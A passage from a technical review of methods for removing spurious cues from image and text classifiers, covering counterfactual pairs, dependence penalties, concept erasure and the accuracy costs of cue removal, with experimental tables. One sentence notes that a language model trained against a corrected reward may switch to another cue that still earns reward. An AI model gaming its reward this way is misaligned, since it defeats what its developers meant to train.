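With perfect pairs, every δ points along the cue, so the penalty affects only the weights on the cue. If each δ also contains random noise with variance σ² in every direction, this adds λσ²‖w‖² to the penalty on average, which shrinks all the weights, including those on the core feature. Raising λ to suppress the cue therefore also suppresses more of the useful signal.

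Their alternative, GRIT, finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most, deletes them from the features and then trains the classifier. Suppose the differences have variance 4 along a background direction and 1 along a direction for bill shape. The penalty also acts on bill shape, a quarter as strongly as on the background. If GRIT is set to remove one direction, it removes the background direction and leaves bill shape alone. The developer has to choose how many directions to remove, and Bai and colleagues chose using validation data that included labels for the cue.

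On a version of Waterbirds with 240 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 52.7% with standard training, 66.8% with the consistency penalty and 70.1% with GRIT. These classifiers used fixed CLIP features, so the figures are not comparable with those of Yadav and colleagues.

The choice of pairs mattered more than the choice between these two methods in a test with two cues. In UrbanCars, a set of car images, both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs in each condition:

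| Pairs used | Worst-group accuracy, consistency penalty | Worst-group accuracy, GRIT |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Background changed | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| Object changed | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| Half of each | 68.3% | 71.9% |

A few pairs can be enough if they target the right cue. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes a related method whose pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. Its premise is that experts frequently know what should not matter, such as which scanner a hospital used.

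### A penalty that needs no pairs

If nobody can make the edits but the training data record the cue, a developer can penalise statistical dependence between the model's output and the cue. Veitch and colleagues turn their two statistical traces of invariance into penalties. Both penalties measure the distance between output distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), estimated on each training batch. The *marginal* penalty compares outputs for different values of the cue over all examples, and the *conditional* penalty does so within each label.

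As with the traces, the right penalty depends on whether the label shapes the input or the input shapes the label. In film reviews, the label comes first, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Suppose 80% of romance reviews are positive but only 40% of horror reviews are. A perfect classifier then labels 80% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews positive, so its marginal penalty is above zero, and training can reduce that penalty only by making the classifier less accurate. Its conditional penalty is zero, because it classifies positive reviews the same way in both genres, and does the same for negative reviews.

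The text causes the label when a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, with the reviewer's sentiment as the nuisance cue. Suppose book reviews tend to be positive, book buyers readily vote reviews helpful, and a review's level of detail is unrelated to its sentiment. A model that looks only at detail gives positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores, so the marginal penalty is zero. But among reviews voted helpful, the negative ones were mostly chosen for their detail, while many positive ones were chosen because they were about books. The model therefore scores the negative ones higher within that label, and the conditional penalty penalizes a model that already ignores sentiment.

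Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by training BERT on Amazon reviews. In one task, where the label shaped the text, they planted an artificial cue in the words "the" and "a". With the conditional penalty, changing the cue altered as few as 1.4% of predictions, and the penalty had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The best figure with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties greatly reduced accuracy. In another task of this kind, the model had to recognise clothing products, and sentiment was the cue. The marginal penalty made that model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did. On the helpfulness task, where the text shaped the label, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed.

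Even the right penalty can be too strong. On MNLI, with negation words as the cue, the conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably, but at its highest strengths the model gave the same answer to every input and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

### Penalties that guess the cue

Some recent methods try to do without a named cue. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, first train a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, with each number ideally controlling one property of the image. They assume that the numbers most correlated with the label are the shortcuts. During training they add random noise to each number in proportion to its correlation v, and a consistency term penalises any change in the output. For small noise this works roughly like a penalty of

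α² × Σ v² × (sensitivity of the output to that number)²,

where α sets the amount of noise.

One test of the method used handwritten digits in two colours. When colour matched the label in every training image, standard training scored 0% on test images with the colours reversed, and the method scored 70.3%. A model that used only shape could reach about 75%, because a quarter of the labels were random errors. When colour carried no information about the label, the method scored 68.8% on ordinary test images, against 74.4% for standard training.

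The assumption suits this test because colour was designed to predict the label better than shape. The method would also add noise to a core feature that predicted the label very well. It also requires the compression to separate the cue from everything else, which is hard with backgrounds. On a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training data, worst-group accuracy was only 31.0%, up from 23.9%. On lymph-node slides from new hospitals, accuracy was 83.3% against 81.6% for standard training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Stain augmentation, which targets this specific cue, did better on similar slides in experiments by Gao and colleagues, although with a different network.

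A second group of methods uses heatmaps of the regions that drive a model's decision. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure that finds regions whose removal moves the model towards a rival class, such as from goose to coot. The procedure blurs or flattens those regions and keeps the image's label. For a classifier trained on CLIP features, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects. With ResNet-101, ImageNet accuracy did not improve and accuracy on renditions rose by less than 2 points.

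These edits don't distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. If the model recognises a swan by its head, the procedure hides the head, and the model has to learn the neck and wings as well. That may make the model more robust, but the edits don't specify which cue it should ignore. The choice of region also seems to explain only part of the result. On renditions, it alone accounted for about 3 of the 18 points gained, and the rest came with a different way of filling in the hidden regions. With a cruder heatmap, the edits slightly lowered accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet. The full method took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

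### Cheap edits still need checking

Language models and image generators have removed most of the work of making edits. An image generator can put a bird in a forest or swap the gender of the person in a portrait, and a language model can reverse the sentiment of a review, which would take a worker five minutes. But someone still has to check that a cue edit left the correct answer unchanged, or that a label-flipping edit changed the answer and little else.

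Human edits needed checking too. Kaushik and colleagues read every edited review and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, they had three other workers vote on each label and discarded about 9% of the data.

Automatic edits that reliably flip the label tend to change more of the text. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edit repeatedly using feedback. Success at flipping the label rose by 78.8% on average, while similarity to the original text fell by about 5%, but generating the edits took much longer. This success is also difficult to measure. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) examined how the choice of judge model affects the measured rate of successful flips, and used human annotators as a check. The annotators could also report that a text fitted more than one label, which a simple count of flips would miss.

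Developers who edit cues usually assume that the edited example keeps its original label. Yadav and colleagues gave every generated image the label of its source photograph, and they leave better filtering of the images to future work. Alavi adds a *validator*, a model that accepts or rejects each edit. The main concern is a *false accept*, an edit that changed the right answer but stays in the training data with its old label. Even a small share of these can undo the benefit of training on the edits. A person therefore labels a small random sample of the accepted edits of each type to get an upper bound on the rate of false accepts, and the developer drops any type whose bound is too high. In Alavi's experiments, a pipeline in which models proposed, made and checked the edits beat standard training on five of six benchmarks, but it did less well than exact edits made with the benchmarks'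 own tools.

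## How much accuracy is lost when a cue is removed?

Removing a nuisance cue can lower accuracy even when every mask or edit works as intended. The cue may have carried information about the label that the core feature lacks. Hiding the cue may also remove part of the core feature. And a model trained without the cue may fit the remaining features worse, even if those features fully determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, distinguish these three losses, and each has a different remedy.

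### Information that only the cue carried

Suppose a core feature agrees with a yes-or-no label 80% of the time, a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The cue is right and the core feature wrong in 18% of cases, while the core feature is right and the cue wrong in 8%. The best classifier therefore follows the cue whenever the two disagree, and is 90% accurate. Removing the cue lowers the best possible accuracy to 80%.

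Let q be the share of deployment cases in which the cue agrees with the label. The classifier that follows the cue has accuracy q, while the one that uses only the core feature still has 80% accuracy. Removing the cue improves accuracy only when q is below 80%. It lowers accuracy by 10 points if q stays at 90% and raises it by 30 points if q falls to 50%.

How much accuracy is lost by removing the cue therefore depends on how far the correlation will shift, which a developer has to estimate because it can't be determined from the training data. If the correlation reverses with probability r, making q 10%, and otherwise stays the same, a classifier that follows the cue averages 90 − 80r percent accuracy. Removal is better once r exceeds one in eight. If the measure is worst-group accuracy instead, the comparison doesn't depend on q, because the classifier that follows the cue gets every example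 wrong where cue and label disagree.

If the core feature had agreed with the label 90% of the time and the cue 80%, the best classifier would have followed the core feature, and removing the cue would not have reduced accuracy. But several cues together can outweigh a core feature. Alavi trained a small network to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating), each matching the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on new pictures with the same mix and 0% in the worst group. Randomising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but the core feature alone supported only about 73%, so accuracy on the original mix fell by roughly 26 points.

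Cats and dogs are not that hard to tell apart, but the network learned from scratch on 8,000 pictures. A better network would have learned more from the animals themselves. The amount of information that only the cue provides therefore depends partly on how much the model can extract from the core feature, here the animal.

### Core information that goes with the cue

The core feature and the cue may overlap. This problem is well known in *concept erasure*, which aims to remove an attribute such as gender from a language model's features while keeping everything else.

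In an invented set of biographies, half are of men and half are of women. Of the women, 80% are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and for the men the percentages are reversed. Every biography makes the profession obvious, so a classifier could be right every time, but someone could then guess the person's gender correctly from its answers 80% of the time. If the answers must be independent of gender, the classifier has to label the same share of men and women as nurses. If that share is 50%, it misclassifies at least 30 of every 100 women and 30 of every 100 men. No other share does better, so the best possible accuracy is 70%.

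*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that removes only the attribute when that is possible. One network turns the original features into a new set, z. A second network reconstructs the originals from z and the attribute's value. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between z and the attribute. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, z retains all the other information. The proof assumes that this other information is itself independent of the attribute. When it isn't, as with the nurses, no method can erase the attribute completely and keep all the other information. In a simulation, a small dependence caused only a small loss.

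Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually erased attributes and tracked how task accuracy fell. The loss was smaller for more capable language models, whose features separate the attributes more cleanly. Better features can't recover the 30 points in the nurse example, though, because that loss comes from requiring independence across all biographies. The conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues requires independence only among people of the same profession, so it would allow the perfect classifier.

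### A worse fit to the remaining features

Removing a cue can lower accuracy even if the core features determine the label exactly and remain unchanged. Khani and Liang showed this for *overparameterised* linear regression, in which there are more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the usual training algorithm finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

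In their example, two core features determine both the label y and the cue s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂.

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

- Without the cue, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. The model predicts 2z₁.
- With the cue, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s also fits, and the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. The model predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

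The training example contains no information about z₂, so the model without the cue ignores z₂. The model with the cue gives z₂ an implicit weight of α, and the true weight is 2. Removing the cue therefore increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, even though the cue, s, contains no information beyond what is in z₁ and z₂.

Removing a cue can also help one group and hurt another. This happens if the example has a third core feature, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with z₃ = 0 in the training example. The model with the cue then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so its implicit weight on z₂ is exactly right and its implicit weight on z₃ has the wrong sign. Removing the cue therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

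For the general condition, let θ and β be the vectors of weights that determine the label and the cue. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training data cover, and Σ the covariance of the features in the test group. The model with the cue gives it the weight

w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

Write M = (I − Π)Σ(I − Π) for the test group's variation in directions that the training data missed. Removing the cue increases that group's error exactly when

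w² × βᵀMβ < 2w × βᵀMθ.

The cue and the label have to be related in the same way in the unseen directions as in the seen ones, and strongly enough. A developer can't check this from the correlation between cue and label. Khani and Liang proved that removing the cue can increase the error even if the cue and the label are independent in both the training and the test data, or if entirely different features determine them.

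The proposed remedy is *robust self-training*, which needs unlabelled examples. A model that uses the cue predicts labels for these examples, and a new model without access to the cue then trains on both the real and the predicted labels. In the linear case, given enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one but puts no weight on s, because it has learned to compute the useful part of s from the core features. In theory, it also repeats the old model's mistakes, such as the wrong sign on z₃.

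Khani and Liang tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the label was whether the person wore lipstick and the cue was whether they wore earrings. They used 1,000 labelled photographs and 50,000 unlabelled ones:

| Group (share of photographs) | With the cue | Without the cue | Without the cue, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither (52.0%) | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
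| Earrings only (3.4%) | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only (28.8%) | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both (15.8%) | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the cue lowered accuracy by one point on average, but the change ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 26. Self-training recovered most of the average loss without the cue. By comparison, the model with the cue would fall to 66.7% accuracy if someone set the earrings value to whichever was worse for each photograph.

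In a similar test with handwritten digits, the gap between the models shrank as training data grew, because more data leave fewer directions unseen. This loss is probably small for common groups in a large dataset, but it may still matter when labels are scarce. Removing one cue can also increase reliance on others.

### How large are the losses in practice?

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, in a setting where the label depends only on the core feature. To measure reliance on the cue, they replaced the core feature with an unrelated one, like swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the blue background, and calculated how strongly the output still followed the original label. They proved that the λ with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where this reliance is positive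 and increasing with λ. A developer who tunes λ on an ordinary validation set will therefore tend to choose a model that uses the cue, and will have to accept somewhat higher in-distribution error to avoid it.

On standard image benchmarks the price is often small. Alavi compared standard training with training on exact edits and with group reweighting (extra weight for the group with the highest loss). Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

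| Dataset | Standard training | Exact edits | Group reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.0% / 74.1% | 97.9% / 94.0% | 96.5% / 86.3% |
| UrbanCars | 98.5% / 20.0% | 97.3% / 94.1% | 95.0% / 80.5% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 95.6% / 44.8% | – | 92.6% / 87.6% |

With exact edits, average accuracy fell by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.2 on UrbanCars. Both tasks have a core feature that a pre-trained network can recognise nearly every time, so the cue added little, unlike in the experiment with cats and dogs. Reweighting lowered the average by 1.5 to 3.5 points. On the celebrity photographs, much of the loss was among men without blond hair, for whom accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 93.1%, while accuracy for blond men rose from 44.8% to 88.3%.

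A stronger correlation between a cue and a class can raise accuracy slightly but greatly reduce performance on unbiased data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment in which trucks were increasingly likely to be white. When this correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but their detection score on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

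The trade-off also appears in larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on sets with a growing share of examples containing misleading cues. Both models improved on kinds of misleading cue that were not in the fine-tuning data but got worse on ordinary examples, possibly because shortcuts had been helping them there.

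### A benchmark in medical imaging

Müller and Berens compared the performance and computing time of several methods for separating a disease from a known cue. In their main design, a network turns each image into four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting the cue, and training penalises statistical dependence between the pairs. The *distance correlation* method calculates this dependence directly from each batch of images, while the *mutual information* method trains a second network to estimate it. They also tested an adversarial method, in which a classifier learns to predict the cue from the features while the main network learns to make that classifier fail. The simplest alternative was rebalancing, which repeats examples of rare combinations of disease and cue.

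On chest X-rays, where the disease was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex, 95% of the training images followed one pairing of sex and diagnosis. The reversed test set had mostly the opposite pairing:

| Method | AUC, original test set | AUC, reversed test set | Sex identified from the disease features | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
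| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

Rebalancing alone achieved nearly all of the gain in AUC and reached its best model sooner than standard training did. Adding the distance-correlation penalty mostly helped hide the patient's sex, bringing the accuracy of identifying it close to the 50% expected from guessing. On retinal scans with an artificial cue, the penalty also raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.90 with rebalancing alone to 0.98.

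The mutual information method worked about as well, but training with it on a small handwritten-digit dataset took 501 minutes, compared with one minute for standard training. The method adds computation only during training, whereas averaging a network over quarter turns also adds computation to every prediction.

Removing the cue may still have reduced accuracy, even though AUC was higher on the original X-ray test. That test set lacked the 95% pairing, and Müller and Berens didn't test on the training mix, where standard training would have looked best. Their gains also depended on a strong correlation. On the digits, no method helped much until the pairing exceeded 85%, and on the retinal scans improvements appeared at around 90%. For X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%.

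### Was the lost accuracy ever real?

Some of the accuracy that a shortcut provides doesn't reflect a real capability, so a developer loses nothing useful by giving it up. The network that scored 99.2% on cats and dogs relied mostly on tints and borders. Ranking patients by hospital alone did well on the pooled pneumonia data, but within either hospital it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Even if the difference between the hospitals never changes, this ranking can't help a doctor decide which patient to treat.

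This argument covers only accuracy that came from the cue's own information. It doesn't apply to the nurses and surgeons, where hiding gender also destroyed information about the profession, or to Khani and Liang's example, where the model without the cue was worse at using a core feature.

Some cues are also legitimate evidence. The habitat behind an animal, for example, helps identify it as long as the animals stay where they live. Keeping only features that influence the outcome can discard useful evidence. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used all the available features predicted better than models restricted to causal ones, both in the original setting and in new ones.

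One explanation, from *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), is that some non-causal features had a stable relationship with the outcome across settings, while the relationship for several causal features shifted. On this account, the experiments don't refute the theory behind causal prediction, because its assumptions didn't hold in the data. For a developer, it still matters more whether a cue will keep its relationship with the label than whether it is a cause, and data from several settings can help test whether the relationship is stable.

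Stability is still not enough to decide every case. Khani and Liang also trained a classifier to flag toxic comments and removed words for identity groups, such as "gay". Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on harmless ones. Some of the lost accuracy was real, because a remark can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. But annotators had also marked "username is gay" as toxic, so part of the measured accuracy was agreement with their prejudice.

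## What happens when some cues are missed or some edits are wrong?

Developers rarely know every nuisance cue in their data, and some of their edits accidentally change an example's correct answer. Either problem can make a model less accurate on some groups than standard training would.

### Mitigating one shortcut can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars images to test the effect of having more than one cue. The model must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars mostly appear with country roads and farm animals. The two cues vary independently within each type of car, so only 0.25% of images have both an unusual background and an unusual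 object.

The team then corrected for one cue at a time. One of their methods discards training images until every combination of car type and cue is equally common. Subtracting the accuracy gaps they report from in-distribution accuracy gives these figures:

| Training data balanced for | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue (standard training) | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
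| Background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both cues | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing for the background lowered accuracy on cars with an unusual object by 30 points, and balancing for the object lowered accuracy on cars with an unusual background by 49 points. Balancing for both closed most of the gaps, but it left so few images that in-distribution accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Three other methods that use records of both cues kept in-distribution accuracy at about 90%. When Li and colleagues gave those methods records of only one cue, accuracy again fell where the other cue was unusual and rose where both cues were unusual.

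Methods that guess the cue had similar trouble, because a network picks up different shortcuts at different points in training. After one pass over the training data, a network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One method more than doubled the accuracy gap for unusual objects when it guessed the cue from the one-pass network. It widened the gap for unusual backgrounds instead when it used the two-pass network.

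The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers use a watermark as a cue for cardboard boxes, because many training pictures of boxes carry Chinese text from the manufacturer. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised one network's accuracy on boxes by 30 points. After training with altered textures or altered backgrounds, the increase was 36 points. But the test set has only 50 pictures of boxes, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

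One remedy edits every known cue and trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit, which kept all the gaps on UrbanCars below 6 points. The paper that proposed it leaves the theory to later work, and *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, still lists the interaction between shortcuts as unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that removing a known shortcut can make a model rely on one that nobody has identified.

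### Why some groups get worse

Alavi worked out when this happens in a simple linear model. A core feature and several cues each point to one of two labels, and each is right with a fixed probability in the training data. Given the label, their errors are independent. A feature that is right with probability ρ has strength

s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

With unlimited data, logistic regression adds up these strengths, with a plus or minus sign depending on which label each feature points to. If the developer edits every training example so that a cue takes a random value, that cue gets a weight of zero. For examples where the core feature is right, the margin is therefore

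core strength + remaining cues that agree with the label − remaining cues that disagree,

and the classifier is correct exactly when the margin is positive.

Suppose the core feature has strength 1.5, cue A has 2 and cue B has 1, which means that they are right 82%, 88% and 73% of the time. The margins are:

| Cues neutralised | Both cues agree | A reversed | B reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
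| None | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without edits, the core feature and B together slightly outweigh A when only A is reversed (1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5). Neutralising B lowers that margin to −0.5, so the classifier gets the whole group wrong. The margin for the group with both cues reversed improves from −1.5 to −0.5, but the classifier still gets that group wrong. Neutralising only B therefore leaves two failing groups instead of one. In general, neutralising a cue makes a correctly classified group fail exactly when the cue agreed with the label in that group and the group's margin was no larger than the cue's strength.

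Alavi proved two general results:

- Worst-group accuracy never falls when the developer neutralises another cue. The lowest margin is the core strength minus the strengths of all the remaining cues, so removing any of them raises it.
- Full coverage is unnecessary once the core feature outweighs the remaining cues combined. In the example, neutralising A is enough, because 1.5 is more than 1. The smallest sufficient set always consists of the strongest cues.

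A detail of the UrbanCars results also fits this rule. If balancing for the background makes it irrelevant, images with an unusual object should be equally hard on either kind of background. Accuracy on these images was 56.2% with the usual background and 56.8% with the unusual one. After balancing for the object, the corresponding figures were 32.9% and 30.7%.

The linear classifier's weight on A stays the same after the developer neutralises B, so its reliance on A doesn't increase. The group fails only because B no longer compensates for A. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gaps can't distinguish this from a real increase in reliance.

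The same rule holds when the core feature and the remaining cues all predict the label correctly in every training example and the classifier separates the labels by the widest possible margin, as gradient descent eventually does. A feature's strength is then the square of its size in the input, so a conspicuous cue influences the classifier more than a faint one, even though both are perfectly reliable.

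### Testing the theory on images

Alavi tested the theory on the pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, training networks with each of the 16 possible sets of cues neutralised. Each cue was stronger than the core feature, so the theory implies that only neutralising all four can fix every group. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.0% with no cue neutralised, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four.

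Neutralising three cues could leave a network dependent on the fourth. When Alavi randomised the patch, the tint and the grating, the network relied only on the border. It was right on 96.1% of new pictures with the usual mix of cues and on 0% of pictures with the border reversed. A network given standard training was at least 93% accurate on most groups of pictures with a single reversed cue, because the other three cues outweighed it.

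Alavi also measured how each group's accuracy changed after neutralising one more cue, which gave 512 comparisons. Of the 371 significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average where the newly neutralised cue had agreed with the label and a remaining cue was reversed.

One failed prediction was that once Alavi had neutralised every reversed cue in a group, neutralising another cue would not affect that group. Such groups lost 8.5 points on average, mostly at the step that neutralised the last cue. The prediction assumes that the core feature is always right, but the networks often misread the animal, and in those pictures they had been getting the right answer from the cues.

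In one run, the network came to rely more on a remaining cue, the grating. After standard training it barely used the grating, and randomising it moved the difference between the network's cat and dog scores by only 0.08 on average, less than some harmless changes did. After training with the other three cues neutralised, randomising the grating moved the difference by 2.97. Logistic regression in the linear model would have kept the same weight on the grating in both cases.

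Learning to ignore some cues doesn't teach a network to ignore others. Alavi added four more artificial cues to the pictures but neutralised only the original four. Accuracy on pictures where only new cues were reversed fell by 42.4 points on average. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of these pictures and improved in none. A language model trained against a corrected reward may likewise switch to another cue that still earns reward.

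The losses were much smaller on real photographs with a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and added a semi-transparent watermark as another cue. The background matched the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. The last column averages the lowest group accuracy in each of five runs:

| Cues neutralised | Both cues agree | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed | Worst group |
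|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.2% |

Neutralising only the background lowered performance by 3.8 points on photographs with a reversed watermark, and neutralising only the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on photographs with a reversed background. Most developers would accept either loss for a gain of 19 to 27 points in the worst group, unless they expect many photographs of the kind that got worse. The background was the stronger cue, and neutralising it first gave the better result, as the theory suggests.

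The theory predicted the direction of these changes but not their size. In Alavi's measurements, the core feature on average outweighed both cues combined even after standard training (about 4.7 against 3.5), so no group should have failed. The errors came from individual photographs whose margins were far below average.

The theory also assumes that the developer edits every training example. When Alavi edited only a random half of the cat and dog pictures at each pass, the cues still predicted the label in the other half, and worst-group accuracy with all four cues covered was 40.3% instead of 70.9%. Editing only half of the bird pictures made little difference.

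### How many wrong edits can training tolerate?

A false accept weakens the core feature. Suppose an edit turns a waterbird into a landbird, and the validator accepts the picture with its old label, "waterbird". The core feature now points to the wrong label. If the core feature was right with probability p before editing, and a share δ of the edited examples are false accepts, it is now right with probability

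p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ.

In Alavi's linear model with logistic regression, the classifier still gets every group right as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

and R is the total strength of the remaining cues.

Suppose the core feature is right 95% of the time and one remaining cue is right 90% of the time. Then σ(R) is 0.9, and the tolerance is 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%. When that share of edits is wrong, the core feature is right in only 90% of the edited examples, so it no longer outweighs the cue. With no remaining cues, σ(R) is 0.5 and the tolerance is 50%. With a second remaining cue that is right 70% of the time, σ(R) is about 0.955, and the two cues together outweigh the core feature even if every edit is correct.

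The tolerance can fall to zero if the classifier fits its training data perfectly. Suppose the developer has neutralised the watermark but not the background, and every genuine training picture shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Suppose also that one false accept shows a landbird on water with the label "waterbird". Any classifier that fits this picture and ignores the watermark has to label landbirds on water as waterbirds, so it fails on the worst group. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy from 100% to 0% after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this. A genuine exception to the cue in the training data would also restore some weight to the core feature.

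Alavi then added false accepts to the bird photographs by pasting in a bird of the other kind and keeping the label. Worst-group accuracy was:

| False accepts | Background neutralised | Both cues neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |

With only the background neutralised, 5% false accepts made the worst group less accurate than it was under standard training (66.5%). When Alavi tested this network on pictures where the bird didn't match the surroundings, its prediction matched the bird in 18% of them, down from 90% without false accepts. With both cues neutralised, 5% false accepts did little harm. The 78.9% in the bottom row overstates the network's ability, because the network classified every bird as a landbird and 78.9% of the birds in each group were landbirds.

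Before running the experiment, Alavi predicted tolerances of 10% with the background neutralised and 50% with both cues neutralised. Both were far too high, because the formula assumes equal numbers of each kind of bird, but only 21% were waterbirds. Once more than 21% of the edits are false accepts, most training pictures of waterbirds are labelled "landbird", and a classifier that ignores the cues does best by calling everything a landbird. A corrected formula gives tolerances of about 3% and 21%. These match the points where accuracy broke down, although Alavi derived the correction after seeing the results.

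Training with a consistency term made false accepts more harmful. With both cues neutralised and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it. When an edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird, the term pushes the network to give the original and edited pictures the same output, and so to ignore the bird.

The networks trained on cats and dogs showed no sharp threshold. With all four cues neutralised, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% when 30% of the edits were wrong. Fitting every training picture was riskier only under partial coverage. When the tint was the only cue left, a false-accept rate of 2% lowered worst-group accuracy from 27.4% to 15.5% in networks that fitted every picture, and from 20.5% to 17.1% in networks with ordinary regularisation. The formula therefore doesn't give a safe error rate for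 a deep network, but partial coverage left less room for error in both experiments.

### How often do real edits go wrong?

Alavi also measured errors with real image editors, including one that redraws the whole picture to follow a written instruction. This editor altered the bird or car in 75–81% of its edits, and the validator, a model that answers questions about images, still accepted many of these. Across three datasets, 38.5%, 63.7% and 81.4% of the accepted edits had an altered object, though not all of these alterations changed the right answer. A second automatic check rejected 9–16% of the accepted edits, but it also made mistakes on unedited pictures.

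Restricting the editor to the area around the object almost eliminated this problem. In later tests on the same datasets, only 1 of 6,922 accepted edits altered the object. But many edits then left the cue unchanged. When Alavi asked for new backgrounds on Waterbirds, the validator reported success for 92.5% of the edits, but a separate background detector confirmed the change in only 53% of the accepted ones. None of the editors could reliably add or remove a watermark. Ineffective edits leave the cue in place, so the developer has less coverage than the list of edits suggests. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% with generated edits and 94.1% with exact ones.

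A validator may also rely on the shortcuts it is supposed to help remove. Alavi used CLIP to classify the birds with watermarks and found a worst-group accuracy of only 73.6%. When CLIP was used to validate edits generated by another network, it accepted 92% of those that altered the bird.

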